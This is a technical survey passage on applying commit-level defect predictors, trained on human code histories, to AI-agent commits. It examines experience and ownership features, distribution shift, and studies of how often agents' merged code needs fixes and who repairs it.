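# Applying defect predictors trained on human commits to AI-generated code

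## What a defect predictor learns from a project's history

A defect predictor is a statistical model that estimates how likely code is to contain a bug, or how likely a change is to introduce one. Teams use these estimates to decide where to focus limited testing and review time. Older predictors rate whole files or modules, usually once per release. A just-in-time predictor rates each commit (a recorded set of changes to a code base) when a developer submits it, while the developer still remembers what the change was for. Mockus and Weiss published an early just-in-time model in 2000, for telephone switch software. Teams at Avaya, BlackBerry and Cisco have since adopted the approach, as Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues note in *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*.

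A defect predictor learns only from past commits, and until recently people wrote almost all of them. A growing share of new commits now comes from language-model agents, programs that take a task in plain words, then edit, run and test code on their own. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on predicting security flaws, reports that GitHub had one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week in early April 2026, and links the growth to coding agents. Those figures include commits by both people and agents. The weekly rate is about fourteen times the 2025 average, and risk scores are attractive now because the number of human reviewers has not grown that much. But the scores are based on the habits and mistakes of human programmers, and it is an open question how much of that carries over to agents' code.

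### From commit history to risk score

The standard method comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013), which covered more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. The method is to collect the project's past commits, label each one as bug-inducing or clean, compute a set of features for each, train a classifier on the labelled features, and run it on every new commit.

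Labelling commits is difficult because developers don't record in the log which commits introduce bugs. The usual method is SZZ, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, which works backwards from repairs. It searches commit messages for words such as "fixed" or "bug" and for bug-report numbers, checks those numbers against the bug tracker, and then uses the version-control system to find the earlier commit that last touched the lines the repair changed. Suppose a developer fixes a crash in March by editing line 3 of a file, and the last commit to touch line 3 dates from January. SZZ labels the January commit bug-inducing. It treats a commit as clean if no repair traces back to it. The method makes many errors, since the last person to touch a line may only have renamed a variable. Its labels also come late, because the January commit looked clean until the March repair.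 Researchers call this delay verification latency.

Keshavarz and Nagappan (2022) applied the procedure at scale to build *ApacheJIT*, a dataset of commits from popular Apache projects. They started from 56,929 reports of bugs that developers had fixed, matched them to 44,202 fixing commits, and traced the deleted lines back to 58,124 candidate commits. They then discarded about half of the candidates, including those dated after the report of the bug they had supposedly caused and those that touched more than 100 files. This left 28,239 bug-inducing commits. The dataset also contains 78,435 clean commits, so its bug rate is 26%. Different filters would have given a different rate, so the bug rates that papers report depend partly on how they filtered commits.

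The 2013 study used fourteen features in five groups, and most later work has kept them. The reasons in the table come from the two studies by Kamei and co-authors.

| Group | Feature | Why it should predict bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | NS: number of subsystems the change touches | A widely spread change is harder to understand |
| Diffusion | ND: number of directories it touches | The same reasoning at a finer grain |
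| Diffusion | NF: number of files it touches | The developer must keep track of every location that needs changing |
| Diffusion | Entropy: how evenly the edited lines spread over those files | The developer must recall and track many scattered edits |
| Size | LA: lines added | More new code gives more room for error |
| Size | LD: lines deleted | Heavy rewriting goes with defects |
| Size | LT: length of the files before the change | Larger files hold more defects |
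| Purpose | FIX: whether the change repairs a bug | Code that needed one repair tends to need more |
| History | NDEV: number of developers who changed the files before | Many hands bring differing designs and coding styles |
| History | AGE: average time since the files last changed | Recently changed code is more fragile |
| History | NUC: number of earlier changes to the files | The developer must recall and track a longer past |
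| Experience | EXP: the author's earlier changes | Experienced developers make fewer mistakes |
| Experience | REXP: the same, with more weight on recent changes | Recent work keeps the author familiar with the system |
| Experience | SEXP: the author's earlier changes to the same subsystems | Local knowledge prevents mistakes |

A commit's entropy is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over the files it edits, where p is each file's share of the edited lines. A commit that edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46. The maximum for three files is 1.58, when the edits are split evenly, and researchers usually divide by that maximum.

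Many of the reasons in the right-hand column are facts about human memory. Scattered edits are risky because people lose track of them, and past experience with a subsystem helps because people remember it. The classifier learns only the correlations that these reasons produced in past commits, not the reasons themselves. When agents write the code, those correlations could therefore persist for a different reason, or they could disappear.

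Diffusion, size and purpose features describe the change, history features describe the past of the files, and experience features describe the author. The experience features fit an AI agent least well. Researchers have extended this list. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) lists review features, such as the number of reviewers and comments, and adds measures of the pull request and of the change to the program's syntax tree. In contrast, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, uses only the content of the changed lines, with no information about who wrote them.

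Kamei, Shihab and co-authors fitted a logistic regression, and a small one is enough to show the mechanics. The coefficients below are invented for illustration:

z = −3.0 + 0.45·ln(1 + LA) + 0.50·ln(1 + NF) + 0.40·FIX − 0.20·ln(1 + EXP)

P(bug) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula uses logarithms because most features are heavily skewed, with many small commits and a few enormous ones. Suppose a developer with 200 earlier commits fixes a bug by adding 60 lines across three files. The terms are −3.0 + 1.85 + 0.69 + 0.40 − 1.06, so z is about −1.12 and the predicted probability of a bug is 25%. If the same 60 lines came from an account with no earlier commits, the last term would be zero and the probability would rise to 49%.

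### Models that take the code as input

A second family of predictors takes the changed code and the commit message directly as input. DeepJIT, from 2019, runs a convolutional neural network over the message and the edited lines. Later systems take a model already trained on large amounts of code, such as CodeBERT, and fine-tune it on labelled commits. *Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction via Bi-modal Change Representation Learning* (2024) calls the hand-made measures "expert features" and the learned ones "semantic features". Some systems, like JIT-Fine, combine both.

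In principle, this family could recognise a bug pattern such as a missing null check, where the fourteen features would show only that someone added sixty lines. In practice, the advantage has been hard to confirm. Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026) compared six established predictors with their own *KG-Commit*, which maintains a continuously updated graph of a repository's files, code structure and commit messages. On 11 Apache projects, KG-Commit had the highest AUC of the seven, 0.809 (0.5 is chance). LApredict, a logistic regression that uses only the number of lines added, reached 0.750, which is most of KG-Commit's gain over chance. A logistic regression on the usual change metrics reached only 0.716.

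There is also some doubt about what the semantic models learn. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+, UniXcoder and Qwen2.5 on 13,432 changes to single functions, then corrupted the test inputs, for example by swapping the added and deleted blocks or reversing the marks that distinguish them. A model that had learned what a change does to a program should perform worse when the change is reversed, but performance hardly changed. *ReDef* concludes that the models rely on surface cues. All four are small or dated compared with the systems that now write code, so the result doesn't show what a current language model could do with a diff. It is still relevant to transfer, because the surface cues in human code (naming, comment style, the wording of messages) can be expected to differ when the author is an agent.

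### How researchers judge a predictor

Three measures recur, and they can disagree about the same model.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen buggy commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off. In their cross-project study, Kamei and colleagues found AUC values between 0.74 and 0.83 for predictors they trained and tested on the same open-source project.

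A good ranking can still be useless to a reviewer with little time, so the second measure limits how much reviewers read. They work down the ranked list until they have read 20% of all changed lines, and the score is the share of bug-inducing commits they have reached by then. When Kamei and colleagues ranked commits by predicted probability alone in 2013, this share was 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, well below the 20% that a random order would give. The commits ranked riskiest are mostly the largest, so reviewers reach the limit after only a few of them. Training a model to predict bugs per changed line instead raised the average to 35%. Hesamolhokama and colleagues report 65% for KG-Commit, but they used other projects and another test protocol, so the difference does not show progress. Because the measure counts review effort in changed lines, the score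 also changes when commits get longer, even if the model and the bugs stay the same.

A defect predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often commits turn out to be buggy. For example, about 30% of the commits it scores at 30% should prove buggy. To measure the expected calibration error, researchers group commits into bins by predicted probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed share of buggy commits in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) reports this error for three predictors on two standard datasets, from the OpenStack and Qt projects. DeepJIT's error was 35% on OpenStack and 33% on Qt, mostly because of overconfidence. The error was 12% and 8% for the CodeBERT-based predictor, and 9% and 3% for LApredict.

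A low calibration error does not show that a model can separate buggy commits from clean ones. About 8% of the Qt commits are buggy, so a model that gave every commit a score of 8% would be almost perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. LApredict partly resembles such a model. It ranked the Qt commits fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74, but it gave nearly all of them low scores, and a cut-off of 0.5 caught only 2.4% of the buggy ones.

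Part of the miscalibration in defect prediction comes from balancing the training data. Bug-inducing commits are a minority, and classifiers trained on imbalanced data tend to perform poorly, so Kamei and colleagues randomly deleted clean commits from the training data until the two classes were equal in size. This helps the classifier separate the classes, but it also inflates the predicted probability of a bug. In a project where 20% of commits are buggy, balancing multiplies the odds of a bug by four, so a commit whose true risk is 20% gets a score of 50%. In a project with a 5% bug rate, a score of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 5%. The usual fix is Platt scaling, which passes the raw scores through a logistic curve. Shahini and colleagues used it to reduce DeepJIT's calibration error on OpenStack from 35% to 2%. But fitting the curve requires a separate set of labelled commits, which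 may not exist for a new kind of author.

Measured performance also depends on how researchers split the data. With a random split, a model can train on commits from 2018 and be tested on one from 2015, which could not happen in deployment. Hesamolhokama and colleagues found that the logistic regression's AUC was 0.754 with random splits and 0.716 when commits arrived in order. In *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, Bludau and Pretschner similarly argue that budget-based evaluations overstate how applicable the predictors are when they ignore time. The two studies by Kamei and co-authors used random tenfold splits, so their figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

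The 2013 study estimates that developers on its open-source projects made 9.4 changes on an average day, 1.9 of which introduced a bug, and that the predictor flagged 3.4 of the 9.4 changes, correctly in 1.3 cases and wrongly in 2.1. Its accuracy is modest, but it is useful because an unnecessary second look at a change takes little time.

### Applying the model to another kind of author

A defect predictor trained on labelled human commits estimates P(bug | x), the probability that a commit with feature values x has a bug, among commits that people wrote. Applying the model to agent commits means using that estimate as if it were P(bug | x) among commits that agents wrote. The transfer question is whether this substitution is sound, and the model's record on human commits does not settle it.

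Defect predictors often fail to transfer even between human teams. In the cross-project study by Kamei and colleagues, a predictor for the build tool Maven-2 reached an AUC of 0.83 when trained on Maven-2's own history. When trained on data from the bug tracker Bugzilla, it reached 0.38, which is worse than guessing because it tended to rank clean commits above buggy ones. Other pairings of training and target projects did nearly as well as a predictor trained on the target's own history. Kamei and his co-authors point to the assumption, shared by defect predictors, that features have similar distributions in training and in use.

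"AI-generated code" covers work with very different levels of human involvement. An autonomous agent receives an issue, plans and writes the change, runs the tests and opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the change), and a person first looks at the result in review. Other agents work under a developer who reads their edits, rejects some and redirects them. In the lightest use of AI, a person writes the code and accepts an occasional completion from an editor. "Agent commit" here means a commit whose code an agent mainly wrote, with or without steering, which excludes this last case. Each case leaves different information in the project's history for a predictor to use. An autonomous agent may commit under a bot account with its own history. A steered agent's work is often committed under the developer's name and so gets the developer's experience features. An accepted completion typically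 leaves no trace. Two commits with the same features x can therefore have received very different amounts of human attention.

Statisticians separate three ways in which training data and use can come apart.

Covariate shift means that the inputs have a different distribution while P(bug | x) stays the same. For instance, agents may write longer commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) sampled 41 commits by the agent OpenHands and 58 human commits from the same projects, and found that the agent commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for the human commits, though these samples are small. Such a shift can reduce accuracy because real models only approximate the relation between size and risk. They fit best where the training data were dense, and the shift moves commits to where the fit is worse. The remedy is to retrain on the human commits, giving extra weight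 to those that resemble agent commits. A second classifier, trained to tell agent commits from human ones, provides the weights. Training it requires authorship labels but no bug labels. Reweighting cannot help with agent commits that have no human counterpart.

In a prior shift, the overall bug rate changes, but the distribution of features within each class, buggy or clean, stays the same. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found bug-inducing commits in a slightly smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones. That would be a prior shift if the bug rate were the only difference, but comparing the rates alone cannot establish this. A pure prior shift multiplies every commit's odds of a bug by the same factor, so the predictor's ranking and AUC stay the same and only its probabilities become inaccurate. If the bug rate falls from 20% to 15%, a predicted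 probability of 25% should become 19%. The same calculation corrects the probabilities when clean commits have been deleted from the training data.

The bug rate of agent commits can be estimated without bug labels if the predictor flags buggy and clean agent commits at the same rates as human ones. Suppose it flags 60% of buggy human commits and 20% of clean ones. If it flags 26% of agent commits, their bug rate must be 15%, because 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.26. At a bug rate of 20%, it would have flagged 28%, so a difference of two percentage points in the flag rate changes the estimate by five. If agents also write longer commits, the predictor will flag more of them for that reason alone, and the estimate will be wrong.

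Concept shift means that the same inputs imply a different risk, and that no single change in the base rate explains the difference. It also occurs between human projects. Kamei and colleagues found that greater developer experience went with lower risk in three open-source projects, but with higher risk in two other open-source projects and one commercial project, possibly because some teams give their most experienced developers the hardest code. A similar shift could occur between people and agents. A commit that touches twelve files is risky for a person, who has to keep twelve places in mind. An agent that searches the repository and reopens every file before editing might make the change safely, or it might make some other mistake that people rarely make.

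These possibilities cannot be distinguished using unlabelled data. Whether agents' twelve-file commits are harmless or dangerous, the stream of commits, their feature values and their scores could be exactly the same. Only the bugs would differ, and those take months to surface. Correcting concept shift therefore requires new bug labels, whereas covariate shift and prior shift can be corrected without them, within the limits above. All three shifts can also happen at once, as when an agent writes longer commits, introduces fewer bugs overall and breaks the link between experience and risk.

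## Developer experience and ownership when the author is an agent

A change's risk depends partly on how well its author knows the code. Researchers cannot measure that knowledge across thousands of commits, so they count the author's past commits. This works tolerably for people, who learn a code base largely by working on it. For an agent, the count depends mostly on whose name is on the commit. It can be zero, some developer's total, or higher than any person's total on the project.

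### What the features count

Three features measure developer experience. EXP counts the author's earlier changes. For REXP, Kamei and colleagues weight each of those changes by 1/(n + 1), where n is its age in years. A developer with three changes this year, four a year ago and three two years ago has an EXP of 10 and an REXP of 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6. SEXP counts only the author's earlier changes to the subsystems that the new change touches, where a subsystem is a top-level directory.

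Total experience (EXP) and recent experience (REXP) had a rank correlation of at least 0.91 in the projects studied, so REXP was left out of the model. The suggested explanation is long-serving contributors, since people who have made many changes in total have usually made many recently. For an agent account less than a year old, REXP equals EXP because every change has full weight. The vendor may replace the underlying language model several times in that year, and the retired models' commits still count in full as the current model's "recent experience".

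NDEV counts the distinct developers who previously changed the files in a commit. If one developer changed file A, and that developer and a colleague both changed files B and C, a commit to all three files has an NDEV of 2. NDEV is a less direct indicator of developers' knowledge than EXP, since it relies on each developer tending to know less of a file when many people change it.

Ownership is one person's share of the changes to a file or component:

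ownership(d, f) = changes to f by developer d / all changes to f

The classic study is *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), in which Bird, Nagappan and colleagues examined Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted changes rather than edited lines, and called anyone with at least 5% of a component's changes a major contributor and anyone below that a minor one (Software Archeology @ RIT, *Week 8 Status*, 2015). Components with many minor contributors, or without a clear main owner, failed more often. The number of minor contributors tracked failures more closely than size, complexity or the amount of recent change did (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, *Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026). Commercial tools still use the 5% threshold. SciTools' *Minor Contributors* documents a metric that counts the git authors responsible for less than 5% of a file's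 commits, and warns that files with many of them have more bugs.

Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) explain in *Code Ownership and Software Quality* that an owner knows the code and takes responsibility for it, and that quality can suffer when either is missing. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) found a relationship between ownership and quality in Windows Vista, Eclipse and Firefox, but it was not equally strong in all three. A later study of open-source projects confirmed the correlation and found that ownership adds little to a model that already has other measures. Kamei and colleagues found that a higher number of previous developers (NDEV) went with higher risk in three of five commercial projects but with lower risk in two of six open-source ones. They suspect that companies assign code to owners more explicitly,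 so each additional developer there is more likely to be an outsider, whereas open-source projects may benefit from more people looking at the code.

These features were therefore uneven stand-ins for knowledge even when people wrote all the code.

### What a pipeline finds in the author field

Git stores one author name and email address with each commit. A feature pipeline groups the project's commits by author and counts them. The result for an agent commit depends on how the agent product and the team have set up their accounts.

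Some agents commit under a shared bot account. EXP then adds up every session that anyone in the project has run. NDEV counts the bot as a single developer, so a file that twelve people have edited only through the bot has an NDEV of 1.

Other agents commit under the name of the developer who launched them. OpenAI's Codex did so in the data Takerngsaksiri and colleagues collected for December 2024 to July 2025, and fewer than 2% of its commits carried any mark of their origin. A commit made this way inherits the developer's experience features and counts toward them, so the features are also wrong for the developer's own later commits.

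A co-author trailer is a line at the end of the commit message that credits a second author. It records the agent's involvement, but the author field usually holds the developer's name. A pipeline that reads only the author field computes the same values with or without the trailer.

The pipeline assigns an EXP, REXP and SEXP of zero to any account or email address with no earlier commits in its data. The model therefore scores a commit by an author whose history is unknown as if it were a newcomer's first commit.

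These situations can alternate within a single piece of work. Takerngsaksiri and co-authors classified the commits in 3,940 merged pull requests from four agents, excluding Codex. On average, 79% of a pull request's commits had an agent's login or a message that revealed an agent's involvement, and in 54% of the pull requests every commit did. The remaining commits came from people or from agents that left no trace. A predictor that scores each commit separately could assign several levels of experience to one task.

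For example, suppose a logistic regression includes the term −0.3 × ln(1 + prior commits), with an invented coefficient somewhat steeper than the one in the earlier example. The model gives a diff a 20% probability of containing a bug when its author is a developer with 200 earlier commits. The table shows the probability for the same diff under other accounts.

| Account in the author field | Prior commits | Term | Odds of a bug | Probability |
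|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with no history | 0 | 0 | 1.23 | 55% |
| Developer | 200 | −1.59 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Shared bot account | 20,000 | −2.97 | 0.06 | 6% |

The odds in the top row are 4.9 times the developer's, and the developer's are 4.0 times the bot's, a 19.5-fold drop from top to bottom. The code is the same in all three rows, and so is what the agent knew about the project when it wrote it.

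The predicted risk also falls as an account accumulates commits. If a new bot account makes 50 commits a day, it reaches 200 in four days, and the predicted risk of this diff drops from 55% to 20%. A developer who has written 200 commits and then launches 600 agent commits under the same name has an EXP of 800. This lowers the predicted risk of their next handwritten commit from 20% to 14%, whether or not they have read any of the agent commits.

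The direction of the error also depends on the project, because the sign of the experience coefficient varies between projects. Kamei and colleagues found that higher SEXP was associated with higher risk in three projects and lower risk in only one. If the coefficient were +0.3 instead of −0.3, the bot's diff would score 50% and the newcomer's 5%.

The effect of a bot's commit count also depends on the type of model. A logistic regression extrapolates its curve to 20,000 commits even if nobody in the training data came close. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can only split on values within the range of its training data. If the most active person had 3,000 commits, the forest puts 20,000 in the same branch as 3,000. This limits the error, but the forest still scores the bot as if it knew the project as well as that person.

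Ownership shifts in a similar way. Suppose Alice made 60 of a file's 100 changes, Bob made 30, and ten other people made one each. Alice owns 60% of the file, and it has ten minor contributors. Agents then make 100 more changes. If they all use one bot account, the bot becomes the owner with 50%, Alice drops to 30%, and the ten minor contributors remain. If instead each of the ten has an agent make ten changes under their own name, each now has 11 of the 200 changes. That is 5.5%, enough to count as a major contributor, even though they have written no more code themselves. The file then has no minor contributors.

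### Whether authorship still shows understanding

*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) makes the most developed case for something like the claim that author features are meaningless for agents. It is a position paper from June and reports no new data. It criticizes metrics that estimate how knowledge of a system is spread among its developers. The best known of these is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project.

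All of these metrics use authorship as evidence that a person understands the code. Wheeler argues that this used to work because a person generally had to write code before it could enter a repository, and had to understand it at least temporarily to write it. When an agent writes a module, a person can merge it without understanding it, and the version history looks the same whether they studied, skimmed or ignored it. Wheeler concludes that the whole family of metrics is invalid for such code and that no reweighting can fix it, because the authorship record doesn't show who understands what. On this argument, it would not help to count only thoroughly reviewed commits, subtract the agent's lines, or discount merges that happened too fast for anyone to have read the code. Wheeler says the replacement has to test comprehension directly, for example by asking developers to predict how the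 system will behave.

The rationale for EXP, SEXP and ownership rests on the same inference, so Wheeler's argument applies to it, though Wheeler does not discuss defect predictors.

Wheeler shows that developers with the same authorship record may now understand the code fully, partly or not at all, but it doesn't follow that authorship is no longer correlated with understanding. Developers who have launched 200 agent commits in a subsystem may know it thoroughly or not at all, and could still know it better on average than colleagues who have never opened it. Wheeler also grants that the record was imperfect before agents, since people forget what they wrote and paste in code they never understood. Determining how much of the correlation remains requires data. The same reasoning applies to reweighting, because deeper review may well make understanding more likely even though it cannot prove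 that the reviewer understood the code.

Wheeler acknowledges that the cited evidence is indirect. One example is a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced developers were about 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed they were about 20% faster. The trial shows that developers can misjudge their own productivity, but it does not show how much they know about code they merged.

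Wheeler says the thesis fails if the truck factor still predicts how well teams resolve incidents in AI-heavy systems as accurately as it did before. Wheeler says the full experiment must wait for a system-wide measure of comprehension, which does not exist yet. But this half needs only version histories and incident records, so a company that has both could run it now.

A further objection is that a defect predictor's features only need to correlate with bugs, whether or not they measure understanding. In human data, experience sometimes predicts bugs for another reason. Tufano, Bavota and colleagues found in *An empirical study on developer‐related factors characterizing fix‐inducing commits* that the commits that later needed a fix came from more experienced developers, who also made the more complex changes. Experience in that data partly reflects who gets the difficult work. Agent accounts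 could carry similar information. If a team sends dependency upgrades to one bot and new features to another, the account name will predict bugs even though neither bot remembers anything. Past failures could also be informative, which is the idea behind the track records that Meta keeps for automated sources.

This objection supports using author features only in a model whose training data includes agent commits. A predictor trained on human commits has learned how risk changes between a person with 20 commits and a person with 2,000, but not how it changes as a bot account accumulates commits, and there is no reason to expect the same coefficient. "Meaningless" is about right for the number that a human-trained model computes from a shared bot account, though it is too strong for author features in general.

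The experience of the developer who steers the agent is a better candidate for the predictor's experience measure. That developer chooses the task, writes the instructions and may catch a wrong result in review, and someone who knows the subsystem should do all of this better. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite work showing that agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the generated code. They also cite a study in which developers felt less ownership of code the more autonomously the agent had worked, so the steering developer's experience probably matters less when the agent works alone. When agent commits are recorded under the developer's own name, the predictor already uses that developer's experience, but the agent commits inflate the count.

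There is no direct comparison of bugs in agent commits launched by experienced and inexperienced developers. The existing evidence is indirect, concerns human attention, and is mixed. Across all the agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, those that later needed a fix had received slightly shorter reviews and fewer review comments. Within a repository, with the number of files held constant, the result for comments reversed. A pull request with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, and review time made no significant difference. Difficult changes probably attract both comments and bugs, so it is hard to tell from such data whether the reviewers' attention helped.

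### Who repairs agents' merged code

One argument for code ownership is that owners return to their code, fix what they broke, and learn from it. According to the studies that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues review, developers fixed roughly half of their own bugs before agents, and named a sense of responsibility as the main reason. *Who Finishes the Job?* examines whether agents' code gets the same treatment.

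The study started with 6,774 merged pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in 891 popular GitHub repositories, and 5,044 merged human pull requests. For each, the researchers looked for a later pull request that merged within 30 days, was described as a fix and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that nearly every change touches. Most of these candidates were unrelated to a bug in the earlier change, so two annotators labelled a sample of 50 pairs and a language model labelled the rest. One of the researchers checked a sample of the model's positive labels and found that 90% were correct.

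Over the full 30 days, 22.9% of agent pull requests had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. In a comparison that restricted agents and people to the same period, 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This outcome is narrower than "introduced a bug" because it misses slow repairs and repairs in other files. It may also partly reflect that quick repairs take less effort when an agent can do them.

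The same agent opened the pull request for 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' code. People opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. These shares differ a good deal between products.

| Original pull request by | Fixes by the same agent | Fixes by people | Fixes by other agents | Same agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 74 | 48 | 3 | 59% |
| Devin | 64 | 21 | 3 | 73% |
| Copilot | 38 | 2 | 0 | 95% |
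| Cursor | 7 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The agents also wrote most of the code in these fixes. Excluding Codex, whose commits aren't marked as its own, the agent made an average of 87.4% of the commits in each fix it opened, and made all of them in 76.4% of the fixes.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues read this as the old pattern of owners fixing their own code, with the agent as the new owner. The comparison is loose because the older figure of about one half is for individual people, while "the same agent" means the same product, perhaps with a different model behind it and a different person giving the instructions. Among human pull requests in this study, people opened 89.1% of the fixes, but that figure includes people who did not write the original change. The data also don't show who noticed the bug. If a developer spots a crash and asks Copilot to repair it, the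 fix appears as Copilot fixing its own code. The result shows who does the repair work, but not whether the agent brought any knowledge from the first change to the second.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study, in which people made 83.2% of all commits to 508 agent-generated files. That result and their own can both be right, because the cited study covers all later work on a file, while theirs covers only direct repairs within a month.

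When a bot repairs its own code, each repair committed under its account raises its EXP and SEXP and its share of the file. A file that one bot wrote and then repaired four times has a single dominant owner, which was a sign of good quality in the Windows data. A model trained on human commits that uses ownership features would therefore tend to rate the bot's next change to that file as safer, even though the four repairs suggest it is riskier. If the model also has a feature for past fixes, that feature would raise the predicted risk.

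Self-repair also affects how much experience human developers gain. In human teams, as the study points out, experienced insiders take over abandoned code, which they can do because they gained experience while its owner was still around. When an agent both writes and repairs a module, no human gains that experience, so the human developers' SEXP stays low in subsystems that a bot maintains. If one of them later edits such a subsystem by hand, the predictor classes them as a newcomer there, which is probably correct. SEXP therefore still works for human authors as long as agents commit under their own accounts.

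### What author features add on human commits

If author features add little to defect prediction for human commits, a team could leave them out for agents without losing much accuracy. Kamei and colleagues mention earlier reports that developer information does not improve prediction.

Guglielmi, D'Aguanno and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Just-In-Time Defect Prediction Models with Developer-Centric Features* (2025) that predictors should use more information about a commit's author. They use the author's email address to find the person's commits from the preceding months in all public GitHub repositories, and derive three groups of features from them. Temporal features include the share of work done in the morning or at night. Change-related features include workload and the average length of commit messages. Project-related features include the number of repositories and how often the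 person switched between them.

They tested these on 42,361 commits from six Apache projects, 2,230 of them buggy. The baseline used the fourteen standard features, which already include EXP, REXP and SEXP, and the combined model added the new ones. Random forests did best. The table gives their average precision (the share of flagged commits that are buggy) and recall (the share of buggy commits that the model flags).

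| Test | Features | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each project | Standard | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.839 |
| Within each project | Standard and new | 0.358 | 0.401 | 0.856 |
| Trained on the other projects | Standard | 0.185 | 0.127 | 0.722 |
| Trained on the other projects | Standard and new | 0.212 | 0.236 | 0.757 |

The abstract gives these gains as relative increases, including an 85.83% increase in cross-project recall, which means that the model caught 24% of the buggy commits instead of 13%. Most of the improvement comes from one project, Lucene, where recall rose from 0.104 to 0.543 and AUC from 0.662 to 0.846. Over the other five projects, the average AUC rose only from 0.734 to 0.740. With Naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, the new features lowered the cross-project AUC from 0.724 to 0.645.

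The within-project gains may also come from overlap between the training and test data. To save computation, the researchers calculated the new features once per developer and month, so all of a person's commits in a given month share the same values. They then split the commits at random. A forest could use these shared values to link test commits to training commits by the same person in the same month, and predict bugs where those training commits were often buggy. The Log4j2 results are consistent with this. The new features raised AUC from 0.870 to 0.910 within the project, the largest increase of the six projects, but only from 0.658 to 0.659 when the model was trained on other projects. A split by date would show how much of the gain is real.

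The study counts how often an automatic selection step kept each feature. A strict ablation would instead remove one group of features at a time and measure the loss. Within projects, the step kept message length in five of the six, and working hours, weekdays, number of repositories and focus in four. It kept the author's total number of recent commits, the new feature most similar to EXP, in only one. In JMeter, which had just 24 contributors, it kept none of the new features.

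These features would transfer to agents even less well than EXP. Guglielmi and colleagues justify many of them by fatigue, stress and divided attention. They found that people who worked mostly in the morning introduced fewer bugs, and that afternoon work was associated with more. An agent's working hours, however, depend on when people start it. The features also draw on activity across all of GitHub, so a bot account that a vendor uses for every customer would look like one developer switching between a vast number of repositories all day, far outside anything in the human data.

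*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, by contrast, uses no data about the developer, because of privacy concerns and because new projects have no history. Prime Video wanted to replace blanket bans on deployment during live sports with a risk score for each change. The study's labels are stricter than those from SZZ. When a change causes an incident, Amazon's engineers must write a report that links the commit responsible. The dataset contains 149 such commits and 2,831 others. To check the results on public data, the study also used 22,300 commits from ApacheJIT, where one commit in twenty was also risky.

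The model uses 28 features in three groups. The first covers code structure, such as nesting depth and the number of methods, the second covers change size, such as lines added and files changed, and the third covers style violations and the type of change. Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracted the structure and size measures and classified the type of change, and conventional analysers counted the style violations. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788 on the Prime Video data. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.846 over the ten test folds. On ApacheJIT the F1 score was 0.771. The ablation on the Prime Video data tested the model without each group in turn and with each group alone.

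| Features in the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| Without code structure | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| Without change size | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| Without style and type | 0.931 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Code structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Change size only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Style and type only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |

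Code structure matters most, and change size adds nothing once the other feature groups are present. The ablation cannot support the study's suggestion that adding developer data would bring diminishing returns, because no version of the model contained developer data. The absolute scores also need confirmation. The gap between the model and a logistic regression, which reached an F1 of only 0.145 on the same task, is unusually wide for this field, and the evaluation used random folds instead of a split by date.

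Guglielmi and colleagues added work habits to a model that already had experience features, while Prime Video built a model without either. The two studies don't contradict each other, and their scores can't be compared because the labels, features and samples all differ. Measuring how much the experience features help would require training the same model on the same commits, in date order, with and without EXP, REXP and SEXP. Prime Video's results do show that a model can perform well in its own evaluation without information about the author. Such a model is not subject to the swings from 6% to 55% in the worked example.

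Prime Video's researchers say their features still apply to AI-generated code because structure and style describe the change itself, whoever wrote it. The same software can compute nesting depth for any diff, but the study reports no results for agent commits, so it doesn't show whether a given depth implies the same risk in an agent's code as in a person's.

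## Size, spread and purpose of agent commits

Lines added, files touched and the age of those files are still well defined when an agent writes the commit, but their typical values may differ from those in human commits. Several groups compared agent and human commits in 2026, and their results seem to contradict each other because the groups counted different things.

### How large agent commits are

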